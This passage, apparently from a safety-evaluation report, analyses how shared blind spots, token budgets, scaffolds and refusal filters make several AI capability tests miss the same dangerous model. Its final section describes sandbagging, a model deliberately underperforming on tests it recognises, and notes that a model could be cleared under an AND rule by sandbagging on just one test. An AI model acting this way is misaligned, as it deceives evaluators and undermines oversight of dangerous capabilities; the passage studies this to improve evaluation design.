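Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor built on the same underlying model, tools and safeguards as the system under audit may share its blind spots, and adding more such auditors cannot lower the miss rate below the share of faults that every one of them would miss. In the example here, two tests with independent misses would let through 4% of dangerous models, far fewer than a hundred tests with the shared blind spot would.

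### The chance of danger after all-negative results

After five negative results, an evaluator wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. If 100 of 1,000 models are again dangerous, false alarms are independent, and each test has a specificity of 0.95, five tests clear about 696 of the 900 safe models. With the blind spot, they also clear 15 dangerous ones, so a cleared model has a 15/711 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.1%. The independence formula gives about 0.005%.

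| Number of negatives | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger with blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 2.1% |

The first negative result provides nearly all the reassurance. After the second, the chance that the model is dangerous rises slightly with each further negative. This happens because almost every dangerous model still in the pool is in the blind spot, where no further test can remove it, while each test still removes 5% of the safe models through false alarms. The rise depends on the assumption that models in the blind spot never test positive, even by accident. If they tested positive as often as safe models do, the chance would level off at about 1.6%.

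A much smaller blind spot would still make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose it contains only 1% of dangerous models and each test's average sensitivity is again 0.80. The miss correlation between any two tests is then about 0.04, which most studies could not distinguish from zero. Yet all five tests would miss about 1.03% of dangerous models, 32 times the rate under independence. A model with five negatives would have a 1 in 680 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 22,000 under independence.

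*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) examines a related problem, in which a person puts one yes-or-no question to several AI models. The person can't tell from a unanimous answer whether the advisers are all right or all wrong. If five advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If they have the same average accuracy but share a blind spot, so that all five are wrong on the same 15% of questions, a unanimous answer is right only about 81% of the time, hardly better than one adviser's answer. They would also split on only 22% of questions instead of 67%, so the panel would look more dependable even though its unanimous answers were less accurate.

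### The same correlation with different results

In the example with the 15% blind spot, any two tests have a miss correlation of 0.706. With only two tests, an evaluator can measure this correlation and calculate the OR rule's sensitivity from it, as the previous section showed. This doesn't work for three or more tests, because different hidden conditions can produce the same correlation between pairs.

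The blind-spot model sorts dangerous systems into two groups. A smoother alternative gives each dangerous system its own miss rate, the same on every test, and spreads those rates across the whole range from 0 to 1. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on that range, the number of tests that miss has a beta-binomial distribution. With parameters *u* and *v*, the average miss rate is u/(u + v), the miss correlation is 1/(u + v + 1), and the chance that all *k* tests miss is

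u/(u + v) × (u + 1)/(u + v + 1) × … × (u + k − 1)/(u + v + k − 1).

Setting u = 1/12 and v = 1/3 reproduces the average miss rate of 0.20 and the correlation of 0.706. For five tests, the product is 0.2 × 13/17 × 25/29 × 37/41 × 49/53 = 0.110.

The last column below describes another pattern with the same average and correlation. About 26% of dangerous systems have a 76% chance of escaping each test, and every test catches the rest.

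| Number of tests | All miss, independent | All miss, blind spot | All miss, beta-binomial | All miss, partial weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.018 |

The three correlated patterns give the same results for one or two tests but differ from the third onwards. For interchangeable tests with this average and this correlation, the blind spot is the worst case and the partial weakness is the best. An evaluator who knew the average and the correlation exactly could therefore say only that between 6.8% and 15% of dangerous systems would get past all five tests.

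In the beta-binomial model, the joint miss rate has no floor, since enough tests would eventually catch everything, but it falls very slowly. Going from 10 tests to 80 only halves it, from about 0.087 to 0.043, because about 4.5% of dangerous systems have a miss rate above 99% on every test. The lack of a floor therefore makes little difference to anyone with a budget for only five or ten tests.

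Ghanem and Al-Bander report the same ambiguity for reviewers who each miss 10% of faults with a correlation of about 0.44. With nine reviewers, the share of faults that all of them miss would be 4.64% under the blind-spot model but only 0.94% under the beta model. They credit the objection to another researcher, Toeda, and now describe the floor in their own model as an upper limit. They still expect some floor wherever one cause defeats every reviewer of a given type, such as a hidden instruction that hijacks a whole family of AI models. That seems right, since a floor depends on whether anything defeats all the tests with certainty, which can't be determined from the correlation between two of them.

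More data of the same kind does not help either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for a common method of certifying groups of AI agents, in which an analyst fits a particular model of dependence and calculates the group's reliability from it. If the true dependence has another form that matches the fitted measurements, extra data narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer. In the paper's experiments, when two copies of one AI model worked on a task in turn, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed, with a correlation of 0.916. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association significantly, but choosing that model from another vendor brought no significant further reduction. These were failures to follow rules during a task, so the 0.916 is weak evidence of the correlation between two evaluations.

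### The effective number of tests

People often summarise correlated tests or judges by an "effective number". For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, it is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Five tests with a correlation of 0.706 have an effective number of 1.31, and adding more such tests could never raise it above 1/0.706 = 1.42. The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household reveal less about a city than ten interviews in different households.

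The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated ones. If each of k tests has a miss rate of *m*, the variance of the proportion that miss is m(1 − m)/k when the tests are independent and (1 + (k − 1)r) times as large when they are correlated. The effective number is the right quantity for someone who averages several judges' scores and wants to know how much that average would fluctuate.

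An OR rule fails only when every test misses, regardless of the average. Estimating the joint miss rate from the effective number of tests means raising 0.20 to the power 1.31, which gives 0.122. The true rate could be 0.150, 0.110 or 0.068, depending on the pattern. The error is much worse for the 1% blind spot. Its correlation of 0.04 gives five tests an effective number of 4.3, which is close to five. Raising 0.20 to that power predicts a joint miss rate of about 0.1%, but the true rate is ten times higher.

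Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss a panel of nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, that carried roughly two independent votes rather than nine. Such a panel could still all miss a problem more often than two independent judges would. If each judge missed 10% of problems, two independent judges would both miss 1%, while nine judges with this effective number of votes could all miss as many as 4.6%.

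### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers debated this forty years ago over N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that interest has returned now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

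Each version corresponds to a test, each input to a dangerous system, and each wrong output to a miss. A majority vote lies between the OR and AND rules. The closest match to an OR rule is a safety system in which either of two programs can shut down a reactor, because it fails to shut the reactor down only if both programs fail on the same input.

The best-known experiment is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 test cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked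 reference program.

The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed. With independent failures, the expected number of shared failures for that pair is less than one.

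Some errors had an obvious common source. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times for this reason and another only 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Four students made a different mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers, but it caused joint failures on only eight inputs. Two programs can contain the same mistake and still seldom fail together, which is a reason to measure joint failures directly instead of inferring them from a list of shared flaws.

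Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, since they had studied one fairly small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The evidence against independence was still overwhelming for the programs they tested. But the tenfold excess shouldn't be applied to AI evaluations, because these programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand on average, and AI tests may miss far more often.

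Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three versions with a majority vote in the experiment were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Every controlled experiment they knew of found some average benefit. Reliability varied widely, though, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

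### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A theory that explained such results was already in print. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programmers who might attempt a task. For each input, they asked what proportion of those programmers would write a program that gets it wrong. Later writers call this proportion the difficulty function. If a developer picks two programmers at random, their programs fail independently on any given input. On an input chosen at random, they both fail with probability

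(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance in difficulty has the same role here as the covariance from the hidden condition, where the miss rate varied instead. For a two-valued condition that lowers two tests' sensitivities by the same amount *d*, the variance is p(1 − p)d², as before. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in any realistic task, teams that work in isolation will still produce programs that fail together. Knight and Leveson found some direct support for this when they asked their students which parts of the problem had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers.

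Littlewood and colleagues give a made-up example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the rest makes between 10% and 70% of programs fail. The average failure rate is 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.0058 squared, or 0.0000336, but the actual joint rate is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. The rates differ because nearly all the failures come from less than 1% of the inputs.

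The number of versions needed can change just as sharply. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail. Under that assumption, a developer would need 17 versions, instead of the five that independence predicts, to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe such a pattern, and the beta-binomial comparison supports their doubt.

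Adding tests can also make majority voting less accurate, but it never lowers the sensitivity of the OR rule. If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, adding versions of the program makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. In one example, seven versions did better than any larger number.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model that Hughes developed for hardware in 1987. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the second is more likely than usual to fail too. If conditions that stop every such pump arise 10% of the time, and the pumps otherwise always work, the chance that no pump starts is 10% with either one pump or two.

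### When the methods differ

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) drops the assumption that all the programmers come from one population. A project might require two teams to use different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both programs fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between the two difficulty functions.

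That covariance can be negative, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose one AI test catches 95% of one half of the dangerous models and 65% of the other half, and a second test does the reverse. Each catches 80% overall. Together they miss only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% of dangerous models, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

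Littlewood thought negative covariance was unlikely in practice, but argued that, other things being equal, choosing from two different populations is still no worse than choosing twice from one. An evaluator can't tell from the mathematics which methods have opposite weaknesses, and so has to show that a new test catches what the others miss.

Proving after the fact that tests miss independently is even harder when the predicted miss rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The goal here is more modest but would still take many trials. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. By the same calculation, 99% confidence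 that five tests jointly miss no more than one dangerous model in 3,125 would take about 14,400 known dangerous models, each caught by at least one test.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design safety equipment speak of common cause failures and rarely try to estimate a whole difficulty function. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Engineers often quantify them with the beta factor, the share of one component's failures whose cause also disables the others.

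For tests, the beta factor is the size of the shared blind spot divided by the average miss rate. The 15% blind spot has a beta factor of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, so three quarters of each test's misses are cases that every test misses. The 1% blind spot has a beta factor of 0.05.

Littlewood cites an earlier engineering study that put the beta factor for real hardware between 0.07 and 0.4. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a much lower range from the safety standard IEC 61508, about 0.005 to 0.05, for deliberately diverse electronics. They calculate a beta factor of up to 0.46 for the panel of nine AI judges. A set of AI evaluations with that beta factor and an average sensitivity of 0.80 could never have an OR sensitivity above about 0.91. This is only a rough guide, since the judges were grading AI outputs and not looking for dangerous capabilities. Even with a beta factor of 0.05, the top of the range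 for diverse electronics, five tests together would miss 32 times as many dangerous models as they would if their misses were independent.

The beta factor is easy to use because it reduces every shared cause to one number, but that number may change when the components improve. Littlewood warns that making each component more reliable may leave the common causes untouched, so that they account for a growing share of the remaining failures. He found little hard evidence either way. The example with the 15% blind spot shows the worst case for AI tests. If developers perfected every test outside the blind spot, each test's sensitivity would rise from 0.80 to 0.85 and the beta factor from 0.75 to 1. Five tests under an OR rule would still catch 85% of dangerous models.

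## Weak elicitation as a shared cause of misses

Evaluators can create a hidden condition themselves through their choices about elicitation, the effort to make a model show its best performance during a test. They choose the wording of the prompts, the scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts) and the token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. A team often makes these choices once and reuses them for every test, which saves work and keeps the scores comparable.

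### From one budget to five negative results

Suppose a team runs five hacking tests on a new model and allows 2 million tokens per attempt. The model can break into the target systems, but it needs about 20 million tokens. On the first test, it maps the network, finds a weak password and is still looking for a way further in when the scaffold stops it, so the grader records a failure. Most of the other tasks end the same way, so the score is below the threshold and the result is negative.

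The other four tests have different tasks and authors, but the same budget cuts the model off in those too, so the team's five negative results all have the same cause.

A small token budget does not always cause joint misses, because some tests need few tokens and a score can fall a long way and still clear its threshold. Researchers have good evidence that small budgets lower scores on many tests at once, but much less evidence about how often this causes joint misses.

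### What larger token budgets reveal

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied token budgets repeatedly in 2026. The first study, in March, was *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular. Each organisation raised the limits on some of its private hacking tasks, AISI to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular to 1,000 turns. Software condensed the earlier part of each attempt so that the model could keep working.

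Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Those released in November 2025 made much better use of the extra budget than older ones. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This helps explain why evaluators stop early, since each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. A single attempt still cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

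AISI warned, using hypothetical figures, that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a risk threshold. It also cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

The follow-up, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered more subjects. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, using one scaffold and running each task ten times per model. In five runs, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the software had saved its answer. It could keep submitting new answers in all ten runs. The next table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use.

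| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Software | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

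The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software-engineering performance by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found smaller software gains mostly because they started from the top of the range of published budgets, by which point most of the improvement had already happened.

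AISI does not specify whether the 25% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. It is probably relative, because the figure reported beside it, about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, almost certainly is. Both benchmarks in that group gained less than 12 points on average in the technical paper. FrontierMath rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, software scores rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%.

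### Hacking tasks and newer models

Token budgets matter most for the hacking tasks, which are also the closest of these tests to dangerous-capability evaluations. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results on 71 short tasks and found that all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. They also looked at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a team with a cap of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

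AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. For the best models on the short hacking tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. These figures come from a fitted curve, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but that uncertainty is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase.

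A likely reason is that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person an hour requires millions of tokens, and one that takes a week requires billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a test for dangerous hacking ability may depend on those tasks.

Newer models generally gain more from large budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and AISI's estimate of the pace of progress over the past year is about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In the paper by McFadyen and colleagues, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its score at the largest budget was 0.94 on the short hacking tasks but only 0.07 on HealthBench. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks,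 depending on the test suite.

This difference between models matters because a hidden condition produces covariance only if some dangerous models have it and others don't. It also makes older models an even poorer guide to sensitivity. If a token budget was adequate for last year's dangerous models but is too small for this year's, sensitivities estimated from last year's models will be too high on every test that uses a lot of tokens.

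### HealthBench and the limits of a shared budget

A small token budget barely lowers scores on some tests. All six models plateaued on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, run code or check its own work. There are fewer chances to do this on a medical question. By this reasoning, a small budget could make several hacking tests miss together without affecting a question-and-answer test about biology.

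HealthBench scores did rise when models were allowed more answers. McFadyen and colleagues set a pass mark at the median score and let each model submit repeatedly. The share of attempts that passed rose by 14 percentage points between the first answer and the best one. Splitting the budget across ten separate attempts, and counting a success if any of them passed, raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Part of the improvement is probably luck, because the automated grader's scores were noisy and the best of ten noisy scores is likely to be too high. Even so, a team that accepts only one answer per question might lower its medical and hacking scores together, which a low token cap would not do.

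Someone combining published results often can't check whether the tests had the same limits. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues consulted about testing conditions, 69% gave no token budget and 93% gave no cap on turns. Disclosure alone would not show whether the models were prompted well. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI evaluations, records whether researchers describe their prompting strategy but does not measure how good the strategy was.

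### Scaffolds that suit some models better

A scaffold can limit a model's performance even when the budget is generous. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general office and research tasks that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. The third has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times with each scaffold, although software failures left some runs incomplete.

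Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst on the harder questions, but only 3 points higher on the easier ones. This excludes attempts that Starace flagged for a fault in the software connecting the scaffolds to the models. Counting failed attempts as wrong answers changes the gaps to 14 and 13 points, so the fault had hidden half of the scaffold's effect on the harder questions and created most of the apparent effect on the easier ones.

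The results contradicted Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. On the harder questions, dividing the work among three roles helped Anthropic's models but not Google's or OpenAI's, and Google's model did best when it wrote the plan first. A team that uses one scaffold for everything may therefore underestimate one family of models on many tests at once, and the results for other families would not reveal the error.

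The comparison has two weaknesses. The simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two, so the tools may account for part of the 28 points. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, mainly to control costs. This shared elicitation choice kept the comparison fair, but it may have lowered all the scores together.

Scaffolds may matter less on tests of behaviour than on tests of ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models in four configurations on safety benchmarks. According to Starace, it found only small scaffold effects when the question format stayed the same.

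### When more computation lowers the score

A bigger budget can also lower scores if the software uses it poorly. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on programming problems. When the models wrote three programs for each problem and then chose one to submit, with up to four times the budget, they scored on average 8.6 percentage points lower than with a single attempt.

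The failure often occurred in the last step, when the model returned no usable choice of program and the software submitted nothing. Yang and colleagues reanalysed the saved programs, this time submitting the first one whenever the choice failed. This changed the loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 3.6 points, with the same programs and at the same cost.

Failures were more severe on agent tasks. Working directly, MiniMax M2.5 solved 11.9% of tasks that involved operating several apps. When it first had to draft several plans and select one, some stage of the procedure failed on as many as 159 of 160 tasks, and its success rate fell to almost zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that these runs mainly measured whether the model could cope with the interface.

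A fault like this could make a capable model fail both a biology test and a hacking test that share only their software. It would resemble the shared blind spot more closely than a tight budget does, because it affects short tasks as well as long ones. It is also easier to find, since the logs contain empty submissions and error messages.

### Refusals and safety filters

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block suspicious ones. Tests for dangerous capabilities consist largely of the requests these safeguards are meant to stop. If a grader scores each refusal as a wrong answer, a model that knows how to do something dangerous can get the same score as one that doesn't.

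Whether that score is a miss depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A refusal accurately shows what an ordinary user can get from the product, assuming the safeguards hold, but it is misleading as evidence of whether the underlying model has the capability. That capability matters if someone steals the model, defeats the filter or has approved access to an unfiltered version.

Outside testers ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. When they blocked a request, testers using Anthropic's API got a refusal and could choose to send the question to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, describes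 the results.

The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered in place of refusals and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its overall score across Vals AI's main set of tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. *Claude Fable 5* lists four benchmarks that the refusals mainly affected, three on academic subjects and one on command-line work. The safeguards lowered several scores together, but only where the questions resembled the forbidden topics.

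An average over many subjects can therefore mislead readers about how much refusals matter. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its general index, most of them scientific. A set of only biology and hacking tests could lose nearly all its tasks to the same filter.

The effect is especially clear on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, because testers have results for the underlying model. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, while Fable's classifiers blocked the tasks. A negative result for Fable on such a test would reflect the filter and would not measure what the model can do.

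### When a different model answers

Falling back to another model replaces one error with another, because the score then mixes answers from two models. The substitute's successes can hide how often the intended model never attempted the task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The testers had to find the switches in a separate log because they were not visible in the answers.

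Fallback to another model can hide or reveal a miss, depending on how strong the substitute is. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 85.02% on 267 command-line tasks with fallback. Counting the 23 tasks that involved another model as failures lowered the score to 79.03%. The difference is about 16 tasks, so the substitutes helped solve about 16 of the 23. If the threshold had been 80%, the test would have been positive only because other models helped.

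Filters also change after release. In July, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model then scored about 10 points lower than in June on a software-engineering benchmark, and about the same on professional-services tasks. An evaluator who didn't know about the classifier might have concluded from the two software scores that the model had become weaker.

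Scaffold and filter can also interact. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that, on one set of biological data problems, the model refused 49.3% of the time with one scaffold and 16.8% with another. A different Claude model usually refused more with the second scaffold. Changing the scaffold may therefore change how many questions reach the model as well as how well it answers them.

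### OpenAI's upper bound

OpenAI corrects for refusals by counting every refused question as correct. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores with and without this adjustment on four tests of practical biology knowledge. OpenAI uses these tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat.

| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes |
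|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changes the tacit-knowledge test from negative to positive. That test has 60 questions, so the raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers, and the adjustment adds 16 more. Astra would have reached the threshold by answering 10 of those 16 correctly. With or without the adjustment, an OR rule over the four tests gives "dangerous" and an AND rule gives "safe". OpenAI decided to treat the model as having the capability.

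SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, corrects for refusals differently, by removing refused questions and calculating accuracy on the rest. On the tacit-knowledge test, this would give about 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. This assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Those may well be harder or more specialised, so 86% could be too high, whereas OpenAI's 90% was calculated as an upper limit.

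But it is a ceiling only with respect to refusals. OpenAI describes its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better elicitation might bring out more. The adjusted 45.37% on published protocols rules out refusals as the reason for that negative result, but weak elicitation on the questions Astra tried to answer could still have caused it.

For its higher biology threshold, OpenAI reported results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had not trained to refuse. On a task that involved predicting how mutations affect a protein, this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On a task about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version scored 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals evidently don't explain why these scores fell below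 their thresholds, but the budget, the scaffold or a real lack of ability still could.

### From lower scores to joint misses

None of these studies measured how often two tests miss the same dangerous model. Most of the benchmarks have no danger threshold, and the researchers report average scores instead of verdicts on models already known to be dangerous. *Safety Under Scaffolding* names tests of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and of deception as the most urgent extension of its methods. AISI's hacking results come closest to measuring shared misses, but they are also success rates on tasks.

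In a hypothetical example, two tests each have a threshold of 50. With an adequate budget, dangerous models' scores on each test follow a bell curve with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10. A model's score on one test is unrelated to its score on the other. Each test then catches about 88.5% of dangerous models.

Now suppose the team's budget is too small for 40% of dangerous models and costs each of them 12 points on both tests, about the average gain on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The mean score of these models falls to 50, so each test catches only half of them. Each test's overall sensitivity becomes

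(0.6 × 0.885) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.731.

The shortage lowers both sensitivities by 0.385 for the models it affects, so the formula for a hidden condition gives a covariance of

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.385 × 0.385 = 0.036,

or a miss correlation of 0.18. Both tests now miss 10.8% of dangerous models, up from 1.3%. Lower sensitivity alone would have raised the figure to 7.2%, and the correlation adds the other 3.6 points.

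The outcome changes a great deal if the same 12-point drop affects other models or if scores start further from the threshold.

| Mean score with an adequate budget | Dangerous models that lose 12 points | Sensitivity of each test | Correlation of scores | Correlation of misses | Both tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | none | 0.885 | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 62 | 40% | 0.731 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 10.8% |
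| 62 | all | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 80 | 40% | 0.985 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05% |

With a mean of 80, the scores are as correlated as with a mean of 62, but only about one dangerous model in 1,900 gets past both tests, because few scores fall far enough to cause a miss. A study of scores alone could not distinguish these two cases. A low correlation also does not guarantee that few models get past both tests. If every dangerous model loses 12 points, the misses are uncorrelated, but a quarter of dangerous models get past both tests. The effect is entirely a loss of sensitivity, which the team would notice only by running the tests, at the same budget, on models it already knew to be dangerous.

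For a single new model, the 40% can instead be the evaluator's probability that the budget is too small if the model is dangerous. Five such tests would all miss a dangerous model about 1 time in 80. Multiplying five miss rates of 0.269, as if the tests were independent, gives about 1 in 700, and an evaluator who assumed the budget was adequate would calculate 1 in 50,000. If the model is dangerous and all five tests are negative, the probability that the budget was too small rises from 40% to 99.9%.

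## Sandbagging and the recognition of tests

A larger token budget helps only if the model uses it. A model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms on a test) can fail even with all the tokens, tools and attempts it needs. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the concern that a model might do badly when it can tell that developers are testing it for a dangerous ability, because a good score could bring more scrutiny or stricter safeguards.

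A model can underperform "deliberately" without a conscious plan. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a dishonest developer could train a model to fool outside evaluators, and that training meant to remove a dangerous ability might only hide it. These cases look alike to an evaluator who combines tests, because in each one a single policy inside the model lowers its results on every test the model recognises.

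### Why one policy makes so many tests miss

Unlike a small token budget, sandbagging can affect short tests as much as long ones. Whether a model sandbags depends on what the test is for, so a quiz, a lab-planning exercise and a hacking task can all miss the same model even if they share no software, authors or budget. A capable model can also lower its score as far as it needs to.

Suppose 10% of dangerous models have a hidden condition, and each of five tests detects 80% of the dangerous models without it. The next table compares two forms of the condition, an accident that halves each test's sensitivity to the affected models and sandbagging that reduces it to zero.

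| Cause | Sensitivity for affected models | Overall sensitivity of each test | Miss correlation | All five miss, if independent | All five miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Sandbagging | 0 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.17% | 10% |

Each test on its own looks only slightly worse in the second row. But doubling both tests' drops in sensitivity quadruples the covariance, and the share of dangerous models that get past all five tests rises about twelvefold. The tests share a blind spot for models that sandbag on everything. Specificity stays the same because safe models lack the ability that a sandbagging model hides.

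### What each rule requires of a sandbagging model

A dangerous model has to underperform on every test to be cleared under an OR rule, but on only one to be cleared under an AND rule. Under the AND rule, it can perform at full ability on the other four tests, which also makes its results look more natural.

The next table shows how much this matters for five tests. It assumes that a sandbagging model always tests negative when it recognises a test and has the usual 80% chance of testing positive when it doesn't. It also assumes that recognising one test makes the model no more likely to recognise another.

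| Chance of recognising each test | OR sensitivity | AND sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0.922 | 0.010 |
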